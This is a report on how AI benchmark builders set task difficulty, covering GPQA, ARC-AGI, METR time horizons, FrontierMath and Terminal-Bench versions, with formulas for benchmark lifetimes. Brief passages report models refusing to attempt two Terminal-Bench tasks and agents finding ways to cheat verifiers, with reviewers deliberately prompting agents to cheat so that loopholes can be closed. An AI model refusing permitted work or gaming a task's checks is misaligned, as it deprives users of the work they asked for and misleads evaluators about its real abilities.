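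Mixing easy and difficult questions can extend a benchmark's life too, but it makes the benchmark less precise at any one time. Under the formula, a question's information adds up to the same total across the ability scale whatever its difficulty, so the builder can choose only which models the question helps measure. With a fixed number of questions, each one meant for future models leaves one fewer for comparing today's.

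Supporters of the middle range can reply that precise scores now may matter more than how long a benchmark stays useful. Someone choosing between two models this month gains nothing from questions that will only help compare later models, and extra questions can be expensive. In a test by Benchek and colleagues with a limit of $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 used about $32 per task on average, so one pass through all 160 tasks would cost about $5,200. If models passed 2% of tasks instead of 50%, matching the precision of 160 tasks would take about 2,000 tasks and $66,000, plus the cost of having experts write them.

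Supporters can also cite Huang and colleagues' questions about Taiwan. After about six weeks, the models' scores no longer fell within the target band, but the questions still distinguished between models.

The reply is strongest when builders can easily choose new tasks. Ndzomga found that a sudden jump in ability can make a mid-range selection outdated faster than gradual progress does, and recommends rerunning the full benchmark when that happens. This works if the full benchmark still contains enough harder tasks. Builders who lack those tasks and have no easy way to write more have a better reason to aim for lower scores at the start.

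## The case for setting difficulty without reference to model scores

Both approaches so far tie a benchmark's difficulty to particular models, and those models go out of date. To understand what the 70% cap on BIG-Bench Extra Hard meant, a reader has to know how capable two Gemini models were in early 2025. Other builders prefer to set difficulty by what people can do, how long a task takes them, or whether anyone has ever solved it, none of which a new model changes.

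On this view, a high score is a finding, not a design failure. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a set of unsolved mathematics problems for models to attempt. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement says of whether models can solve them, "if they can, so be it", and explains that the group chose problems that mattered to mathematicians, without selecting them to be difficult for AI.

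The main argument for this approach is that scores keep their meaning. "This model solves what experts solve" will be as clear in five years as it is now, whereas "models score below 30%" describes only the models available at the time. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues along these lines in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anyone can understand that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds at about half of the software tasks that take an engineer five hours, without knowing how any other model performs.

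### GPQA: questions that experts answer and other scientists do not

GPQA is a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. They hired people who had or were pursuing doctorates to write questions in their own fields. Two other experts in the same field and three highly skilled people from other fields then tried each question. The non-experts could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Writers earned bonuses when the experts were right and the non-experts were wrong. Across all the questions, experts were right about 65% of the time and non-experts about 34%.

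GPQA Diamond, the strictest subset, has 198 questions. For each question, both experts had to agree with the writer's answer, although one could do so after recognising a mistake. At least two of the three non-experts also had to answer incorrectly.

This works like a failure filter with people in place of models, and it distorts human scores in the same way. The non-experts scored about 22% on Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the experts scored about 81%. OpenAI later recruited people with doctorates to answer the same questions, and they scored about 70%. Their answers were not used to select the questions, so 70% is probably the fairer figure to compare with models.

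The best model score rose from 38.8% at release to above 70% in September 2024, with OpenAI's o1, and Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. By then the benchmark had little room left to measure improvement, but the 2024 result still shows that a model answered specialist questions more accurately than specialists did. The human score is only one point on the scale, however, so it does not help anyone interpret the difference between 92% and 94%.

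### ARC-AGI: puzzles for the general public

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, builds puzzles that people can solve without specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. More than 400 people without special training tried the puzzles, and at least two people solved each one within two attempts.

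That guarantee does not show how well a typical person does. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 forum post, gives the average human score as 60%. A later post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, uses the Foundation's data. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle in the set used for testing models solved it, which makes the average score 53% or lower. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, so it had caught up with the average participant by the second estimate but not the first.

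A score can also become misleading if models train on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the code numbers that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The Foundation believes that developers' training data now contains many puzzles of this type, whether or not the developers intended this. If so, a model that matches people on ARC-AGI-2 may have trained on far more similar puzzles than those people had seen, and equal scores would not show an equal ability to handle new problems.

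#### What a score on ARC-AGI-3 means

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games, which the Foundation calls environments. Players receive no instructions and must discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The Foundation tested 414 candidate environments on 486 members of the public, with ten people attempting each one, and considered for inclusion only those that at least two people completed in full.

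Two out of ten is a low bar, because an environment that only one person in ten could complete would still qualify about 26% of the time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public environments, where people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone finished the easiest environment, but only two of 14 players finished the hardest. The Foundation describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, which is true in the sense that at least one person solved each environment, but 100% is not the average human score.

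Models' scores, by contrast, depend on how many actions they take to complete each level. For each level, the Foundation divides a baseline number of actions by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. The baseline is the median for only the people who completed that level. Later levels carry more weight. If a model finished only the first of five levels in every environment, using four times the baseline number of actions, it would score about 0.4%.

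At launch, the best of four frontier models scored 0.5% and the worst 0.1%. On a forum, *momom2's shortform* called the Foundation's comparison of 100% for humans with less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the choice of measure had produced the striking result. The two figures are on different scales, but the models still failed, since anyone who completed most of the levels at a reasonable speed would score at least 1%.

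ARC-AGI-3 did not stay difficult for long. After the launch models were tested, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which was released about six months after the benchmark. Astra got that score in a standard setup where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also kept its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next.

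Fixing difficulty by human performance therefore did not prevent rapid saturation in the second setup, but it did make the result easier to understand. In that setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, which is a clear measure of how efficiently it learned the games. However, the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% shows that evaluators who use a human baseline still have to decide what the model should be allowed to use.

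### METR: tasks rated by human working time

METR's approach gives a task a place on a scale instead of asking only whether people can do it. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and rates each task by the average time that successful attempts took. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, much like the one in item response theory:

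*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(log *h* − log *t*)))

As before, *p* is the chance of success and *a* is the steepness of the curve. Here, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which *p* is 50%. Unlike the earlier formula, this one bases a task's difficulty on human working time, so the difficulty does not depend on which models have tried the task.

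Because the result is a length of time, the scale has no built-in maximum. Its practical limit is the longest task in the set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated earlier results:

| Model | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on the revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
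| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The models had not changed, but the estimates for older ones fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Measuring difficulty by how long tasks take people provides a fixed unit, but the result still depends on which tasks of a given length METR includes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

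Extra human time also doesn't always make a task harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and compared it with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

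#### The cost of timing people

Measuring how long people take to complete tasks takes longer as models improve, because the tasks useful for testing the models get longer. METR had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. A single attempt at each of the other 26 would take professionals at least 208 hours in total, and a reliable average needs several successful attempts per task.

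Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects individual time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals for harder tasks, which might change doubling times more.

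When METR released the expanded version of the set in January 2026, the latest models already failed relatively few of its tasks, and by May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. When models fail so few tasks, small choices in the analysis start to affect the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

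METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer tasks, with estimated human times (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continues, timing one person on one task at the limit of models' ability will take about a month by the summer of 2027.

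### Epoch AI: problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems need no human baseline, because a model is compared with everyone who has tried to solve them. For each of the 14 problems in Epoch AI's first release, mathematicians estimated how many of their colleagues had made a serious attempt. The lowest estimate was two to four, and the highest was 50 to 100. They also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need to have a 50% chance of solving the problem. These guesses ranged from a week to ten years, and the mathematicians warned that the guesses might be no better than noise.

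The collection, FrontierMath Open Problems, had grown to 50 problems by its full launch in July 2026. An editorial board sorts them into four levels, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Epoch AI records which levels AI has reached instead of giving models a percentage score. It removes each problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the answer. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the first problem AI solved was a "moderately interesting" one, a 2019 conjecture that its two authors had tried and failed to prove.

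Checking an answer that nobody knows is difficult. Epoch AI includes only problems whose solutions a program can check, such as finding a polynomial with certain properties, which excludes most research mathematics. A program can confirm that a proposed solution has the required properties, but not that no solution exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the program could accept. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two more problems because their checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions.

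*FrontierMath Erdős*, released in September 2026, requires formal proofs. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Paul Erdős's questions, selected important and difficult ones from the 652 that were still open. Adamczewski and Bloom turned these into 68 statements in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A model succeeds by proving or disproving a statement, so the task is fair even if the conjecture is false. Software can check the proof.

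The drawback of requiring proofs in Lean is that models must write out every step, including known results that Lean's library lacks. When an OpenAI model settled one Erdős problem, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The alternative is human review, but First Proof, a project that accepts ordinary written proofs, needed 30 expert referees for 39 submissions.

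Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, with one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) and four other models solved none. The result shows that AI can solve some significant open problems, which is remarkable whatever later models do. But it is a poor way to rank the five models, because if two equally good models solved two problems between them, one model would have solved both half the time.

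The score also depends on the budget. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official test. Every successful attempt on those three problems exceeded the official test's $300 limit.

### How far models influenced the choice of tasks

Rein and colleagues ran models on GPQA, and Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on its first open problems. Both groups reported the results but did not use them to choose questions.

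ARC-AGI-3 is a less clear example of setting difficulty without reference to model scores. The Foundation released six trial environments in the summer of 2025, three of them publicly, and held a competition that a purpose-built program won with a score of 12.58%. It used these early AI tests to check its design. It also required that a program pressing buttons at random solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with exceptions for some opening levels. This is a pass-rate cap, but it applies to random play rather than to a trained model. *ARC-AGI-3* describes no rule for selecting environments by the scores of frontier models.

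Open problems are already selected for difficulty, because every attempt to solve them has failed. By August 2026 AI had solved several well-known Erdős problems, so Bloom could choose only from those that remained. Nobody had to run a model to make this selection, because mathematicians and AI companies had been attempting the problems for months. The low starting scores were thus partly a result of selection, as on Humanity's Last Exam, but here the problems also had to be ones that no human had solved.

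Model scores matter most in deciding when to make a new version. METR added longer tasks because models could do most of the existing ones. The ARC Prize Foundation describes the gap it measures as a moving target that requires new benchmarks as AI improves. Human performance can define what a score means on each version, but builders still have to supply harder tasks when models reach the top of the scale.

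## The case for replacing tasks as models improve

Builders who set difficulty by human performance still had to release harder versions when models caught up. Supporters of the fourth view think builders should plan for this from the start. If no set of tasks stays difficult, builders should keep replacing the tasks while keeping the benchmark's name and purpose.

In 2021, Douwe Kiela and colleagues made an early attempt to replace tasks as models improved with Dynabench, an online platform for testing language models. People wrote examples that a current model got wrong but that other people could answer. Researchers used these examples to test and train better models, and people then wrote new examples for the next round to try to fool those models. Later projects have kept most of their tasks from one version to the next and replaced the rest.

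### LiveBench's partial updates

LiveBench's builders replace about a sixth of its questions at a time, choosing which to retire based partly on age and partly on how easy the questions have become. They also withhold the newest questions for a month so that developers cannot train models on them during that time.

Suppose an update replaces a sixth of a benchmark's questions, and the best model answers 90% of the questions it removes correctly but only 40% of those it adds. The model's overall score then falls by about 8 points. As long as models gain no more than that between updates, the builders can keep the top score within a target range for years. But they would need a steady supply of questions that the best model usually fails, and each new batch would have to be harder than the last. After six updates, few of the original questions may remain, so a score of 60% would no longer be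 comparable to a score of 60% at the start.

### Terminal-Bench before version 3.0

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they can do by typing commands into a computer. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute led its first release. In one task, described in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, the agent must train a Yelp review classifier that takes up less than 150 megabytes and is at least 62% accurate on reviews the agent has not seen. A program called a verifier checks the work, and the agent gets credit only if the work passes every check.

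Terminal-Bench 1.0 came out in May 2025 with 80 tasks. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, wrote that they had "never intended for Terminal-Bench to stop with 1.0". Agents were improving, and some tasks had proved unreliable. One depended on YouTube, which kept changing its bot protections, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 followed on 7 November 2025 with 89 harder and more carefully checked tasks. Merrill, Shaw and colleagues reported in *Terminal-Bench* that frontier models solved fewer than 65% of them, though there was no published target for this figure.

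Terminal-Bench 2.1, from May 2026, kept the same 89 tasks but repaired some of them. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, describes an audit that found defects in 28. The repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their order (rank correlation 0.958). Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists 14 combinations of model and agent software that ran on both versions, and their scores rose by an average of 4.8 points.

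Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 83.8% on version 2.1. The repairs probably explain about five points of the increase from below 65%, and better models explain most of the rest. By September, the top five entries on the official leaderboard, which Harbor hosts, scored between 85.8% and 87.4%. Each had a margin of error of 1.4 to 1.9 points, so by then the benchmark gave little evidence of which was best.

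### Version 3.0 and its 30% target

The Terminal-Bench maintainers did set a target for version 3.0. In March 2026 they called for contributors to help write 100 tasks "targeting at most 30% solve rate from the best models at release". Each task had to be work that someone would pay a person to do. Contributors could make tasks difficult by choosing jobs that take several days, computer systems with many parts, or problems that need specialist knowledge.

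This capped the pass rate on the whole benchmark for the best models at release, some of which did not exist while contributors were writing tasks. When version 3.0 came out in July, it had 74 tasks instead of 100, and two models exceeded the cap. Terminal-Bench reported 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.8% for Fable 5.

The cap probably failed because better models came out in the few weeks before publication. Contributions were due to close at the end of May, Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed on 26 June. Of the models in the launch results, the best one available before the deadline was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 21.1%, so the tasks were probably hard enough for the models that contributors could try. A builder who wants scores to stay below 30% at release has to leave a margin for models that are not out yet.

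Version 3.0 separated models better than version 2.1. The maintainers point out that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0. The table also includes version 4.0, which appeared a month later.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
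| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |

Lower scores explain only part of the wider gap. If the tasks within each version were equally difficult and the two models differed in ability by the same amount on both versions, the S-shaped curve of item response theory would predict a gap of about 7 points on version 3.0. The actual gap was nearly twice that. Version 3.0 covers longer jobs and a wider range of fields, from chip design to business decisions, and Fable 5 may have a larger advantage at this kind of work. Making the old tasks harder without changing what they tested might have widened the gap much less.

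### What version 4.0 removed and repaired

In August 2026 the maintainers released version 4.0 with 66 tasks. They removed eight, fixed 19 and added none. According to Terminal-Bench, only two of the eight were removed because they were saturated. Of the others, models refused to attempt two, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

The maintainers call a task saturated when every model in the latest generation of every family solves it five times out of five. A family is a developer's line of models, such as Claude, and includes smaller and larger versions, all of which must succeed every time. If the maintainers tested eight models and each had a 95% chance of solving a task on any attempt, all 40 attempts would succeed only about 13% of the time, so the task would usually stay. The rule removes tasks that don't distinguish between current models,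 but it doesn't keep the top score below any particular level, because a task that the best models always solve stays in the benchmark if the others sometimes fail it.

Version 4.0 also gave agents eight hours for every task and recalibrated the memory and processing power. Tight limits had made earlier results hard to interpret. On version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that running the same OpenAI model in different agent software could lower its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and that allowing more time for each task closed the gap. The slower software had been running out of time on tasks the model could do.

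With these changes, version 4.0 was easier than version 3.0 for some of the strongest models. Fable 5's score rose from 33.8% to 44.5%. Removing eight tasks could have raised it to about 38% at most, if Fable 5 had failed all eight on version 3.0, so the rest of the gain must have come from the repairs, the new limits or differences between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.9 points. The two models were almost level on version 3.0, but Fable 5 led by 7 points on version 4.0.

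Newer models then raised the top score much further. In October, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard showed Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, at 64.8%. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first with 67.2% on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, which reports the independent tester's own runs.

### Rerun, regrade or reuse

Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* compares a benchmark to software, which developers release early, repair when users report faults and keep extending. A typical task in version 3.0 has 20 files and about 4,000 lines of code, so nobody can find every fault by reading it. Agents on the leaderboard will find unexpected solutions and new ways to cheat, and the maintainers can use the records of those runs to improve the tasks.

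Frequent updates would be impractical if every change required retesting every model. The maintainers therefore give each version a three-part number, such as 4.0.0, and which part they increase depends on what users should do with earlier results.

| Part that goes up | Example of a change | What happens to earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | New instructions or a longer time limit | Agents attempt the changed tasks again |
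| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | A verifier that no longer rejects correct work | The new verifier grades the saved work |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Corrected documentation | The results stand |

One of the tasks repaired for version 2.1 shows the difference. Its instructions specified PostgreSQL, a database system, but its tests were written for code in another system, Spark SQL. Under the new scheme, maintainers who corrected only the tests could regrade the code that agents had already written. If they corrected the instructions instead, agents would have to do the task again, because they had been working towards a different goal.

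Regrading is possible because, since version 3.0, the software saves an agent's finished files and passes them to a verifier in a separate environment. One example is version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis describes as the same 66 tasks with updated verifiers. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 at 64.8% on version 4.0 and 65.8% on version 4.1, a difference well within the 3.1-point margin of error.

The potential savings are large. The costs Snorkel AI gives for 22 of the 23 entries on its October leaderboard for version 4.0 total about $80,000. Rerunning one task of average cost for those 22 entries would cost about $1,200, and regrading it would require no new agent runs. The move to version 4.0 could not have saved much this way, because the new time limit applied to every task, so every task had to be rerun.

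### Comparing scores from different versions

The most obvious objection to replacing tasks is that scores from different versions do not measure the same thing. The best score rose from 34.4% on version 3.0 in July to 64.8% on version 4.0 in October, but part of that 30-point rise came from changes to the benchmark. Only results for models run on both versions give a rough idea of how much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 3 points higher on version 4.0 and Fable 5 about 11 points higher, so newer models account for most of the rise.

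Terminal-Bench's maintainers reply that each leaderboard belongs to one version and that they update older models' results, so readers can compare Opus 5.5 with Fable 5 on version 4.0. The numbering may still mislead people, because they expect a new first number to mean a sequel, and version 4.0 is mostly a repair of version 3.0. The maintainers accept that this "might be confusing" in the short term.

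Updating old results solves the problem only for models that someone still tests. The oldest model on Snorkel AI's October leaderboard for version 4.0 came out in May 2026, so that leaderboard cannot show how far agents have come since version 2.0 appeared the previous November. Artificial Analysis partly fills this gap by running some models from early 2025, including Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Meanwhile, Vals AI has archived version 2.1 and no longer runs new models on it. Its last leader was Opus 5.5, at 87.64%. Statistical methods can put results from two versions on one scale, but only if enough models have been tested on both.

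#### Progress that the score no longer shows

Removing solved tasks can also hide progress. If a model solves 37 of 74 tasks, it scores 50%. If the maintainers then remove ten of the tasks it solved, its score falls to 42%, although it can do everything it could before. When maintainers do this repeatedly, the top score may stay near 50% for years while models improve a great deal, and anyone who looks only at that score would conclude that models had not improved. They would also not notice if a new model had become worse at the simple tasks.

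Removing tasks has had little effect on Terminal-Bench scores so far. Taking out two tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol always solved would lower its score on version 3.0 by less than 2 points. The maintainers argue that a task every model solves "no longer meaningfully differentiates between models", and old versions remain available for anyone who wants a long-term record. This is a good answer for someone choosing between current models, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know how quickly AI is improving, who needs testers to keep paying for runs on tasks that no longer help compare products.

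### The work of keeping a benchmark current

More than 100 people contributed to version 3.0 or reviewed its tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), a blog post by Justin Bauer, one of the senior reviewers, describes how each task is checked. An automated review applies 35 criteria, and the reference solution must receive full marks while an agent that does nothing receives none. Frontier agents then attempt the task, and reviewers read what they did. Other agents are told to cheat so that reviewers can close any loopholes they find. Bauer still found a small number of tasks that had passed every check but could not be solved as written.

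This work has no natural end and needs continued funding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI, which all have models on the leaderboard, helped fund the runs for Terminal-Bench 4.0, as did the Laude Institute. Snorkel AI, which sells training data and also supports Terminal-Bench, announced in October 2026 that it was raising its commitment to open benchmarks from $3 million to $30 million. If the money or the volunteers ran out, Terminal-Bench would become a fixed benchmark.

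The maintainers reply that fixed benchmarks also take a lot of work. Builders spend months on a new set of tasks, leave the faulty ones uncorrected, and start again when models have solved the rest. Many builders issue new editions anyway. Artificial Analysis lists a second version of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, and HLE-Diamond, a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The maintainers also think that builders of fixed benchmarks have a reason not to point out known faults, since doing so might discourage developers from using the benchmark, while regular updates make it normal to admit mistakes.

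### Whether new tasks can keep up

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have repaired their benchmark quickly, but they haven't yet shown that they can replace tasks as fast as models learn to do them. Neither version 4.0 nor version 4.1 added any tasks, though the maintainers are looking for more difficult ones for later releases. By late November, the best score on version 4.1 was 71.2%, from a system called Copilot Fusion.

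Scores have risen even faster on a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks from researchers' own work and also describes itself as continuous. The best score was 30.0% when the first version came out in August 2026. By October, Snorkel AI was listing GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, at 68.1%.

Restoring the original difficulty would take many new tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2% on version 4.0, equivalent to solving about 44 of the 66 tasks. To lower that score to the 34.4% at which version 3.0 started, the maintainers would have to add more than 60 tasks that the model always failed, or remove 33 (half the benchmark) that it always solved. Writing and reviewing the 74 tasks of version 3.0 took about four months, and the best score roughly doubled over the next four.

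## How much time a lower starting score buys

If Terminal-Bench 3.0 had started at 10% instead of 34.4%, its maintainers would have had longer before they needed new tasks. How much longer depends on how fast scores rise. Steady improvement adds fewer percentage points near 0% and 100% than in the middle, so a builder has to convert scores into a measure of ability that grows more evenly before comparing starting points.

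### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, derived such a measure from existing benchmark results. Their formula closely resembles the one in item response theory:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*p* is a model's score on a benchmark, from 0 to 1. *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale, and the model scores 50% when the two are equal. The benchmark's slope, *α*, sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases, and e is the constant, about 2.718.

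The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can probably do most of the others, so scores climb steeply once models reach that level. Scores climb more gradually if some tasks are much harder than others.

In item response theory, the curve describes a single question, but Ho and colleagues fitted one curve to each benchmark's overall score because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had been tested on all the same benchmarks, but a model's scores on any two showed how their difficulty compared. With enough of these links, the team could place an early model and a recent one on the same scale even if they had no benchmark in common.

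Although the formula contains no dates, the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's growth is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for capability is a simplification. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81% of the variation between models on average, which is good enough for comparing starting points but not for predicting the month in which models will reach a particular target.

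### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, where several of the paper's authors work, publishes a regularly updated version of this scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The index is based on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best non-reasoning models had been gaining 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models runs from o1-mini, at 136.6, to Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 in June 2026.

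In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. The old method found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores. The new Bayesian method produces a range of plausible values for each. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. For example, it can now estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The growth rate of 14 points a year comes from data that Epoch AI collected before the change, but it should still be roughly right.

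The new method cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9% (*Methodology*). Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. Any S-shaped curve has this problem, because a perfect score shows that a model is far above the benchmark's level but not how far, and a score of zero shows only that it is far below.

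### From a score to a length of time

Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a benchmark in terms of the score:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α*(*C* − *D*)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. If the best model's capability grows by *g* points a year, its logit on the benchmark grows by *α* × *g* a year, so the time it takes to go from a score of *p*₀ to a score of *p*₁ is:

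years = [logit(*p*₁) − logit(*p*₀)] / (*α* × *g*)

If we treat 90% as the point where a benchmark has little headroom left, the best model's score has to rise by the 6.1 logits worked out earlier from a start of 2%, and by 3.0 logits from a start of 30%. A benchmark that starts at 2% therefore lasts about twice as long as one that starts at 30%, even though its starting score is fifteen times lower.

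Each further reduction also adds less time than it seems to. Halving a low starting score, whether from 4% to 2% or from 2% to 1%, lowers it by only about 0.7 logits.

### A worked example

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam can be used to convert logits into months. The best score in its first paper, in January 2025, was o1's 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out about 21.5 months later. The score rose by 3.5 logits, or 1.95 logits a year. At this pace, a benchmark that starts at 30% reaches 90% in about 1.6 years, and one that starts at 70% takes about 0.7 years.

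o1 answered without tools while Fable 5.2 could use them, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. On Phan and colleagues' exam, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. The difference is about 0.33 logits, or two months of progress.

Claude Fable 5's score without tools gives a fairer comparison. It was 59.0% in June 2026, according to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, which takes the figure from Anthropic's own results. The rise from o1's 8% is 2.8 logits in about 16.5 months, or 2.0 logits a year.

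The ECI leads to a similar estimate. Fable 5 scores 19.8 points higher than o1 on the index, so the exam's slope is about 0.14 logits per point. At 14 points a year, that is again 2.0 logits a year.

This pace may be slightly too high, because the exam's failure filter probably lowered o1's first score. Measured from the 25.3% scored by GPT-5, which was not used in the filtering, the pace is about 1.7 logits a year, which would make each of the times below about a sixth longer.

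The table is this report's own calculation and assumes progress of 2 logits a year. The last column shows how much of that time the best model scores below 15%, where the benchmark measures it poorly.

| Starting score | Logits to 90% | Months to 90% | Months below 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.1 | 37 | 13 |
| 5% | 5.1 | 31 | 7 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 26 | 3 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 18 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 13 | 0 |
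| 70% | 1.35 | 8 | 0 |

These lifetimes are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. Lowering the starting score from 30% to 2% adds about 18 months to a benchmark's life. But the best model scores below 15% for 13 of those months, so the benchmark measures that model well for only about five extra months.

### How long a cap or band can last

The same arithmetic gives the calibration lifetime, which ends when the best model's pass rate leaves the target range. A range of 30% to 70% is about 1.7 logits wide. At 2 logits a year, the best model leaves it after about ten months if it starts at 30%, or about five if it starts at 50%.

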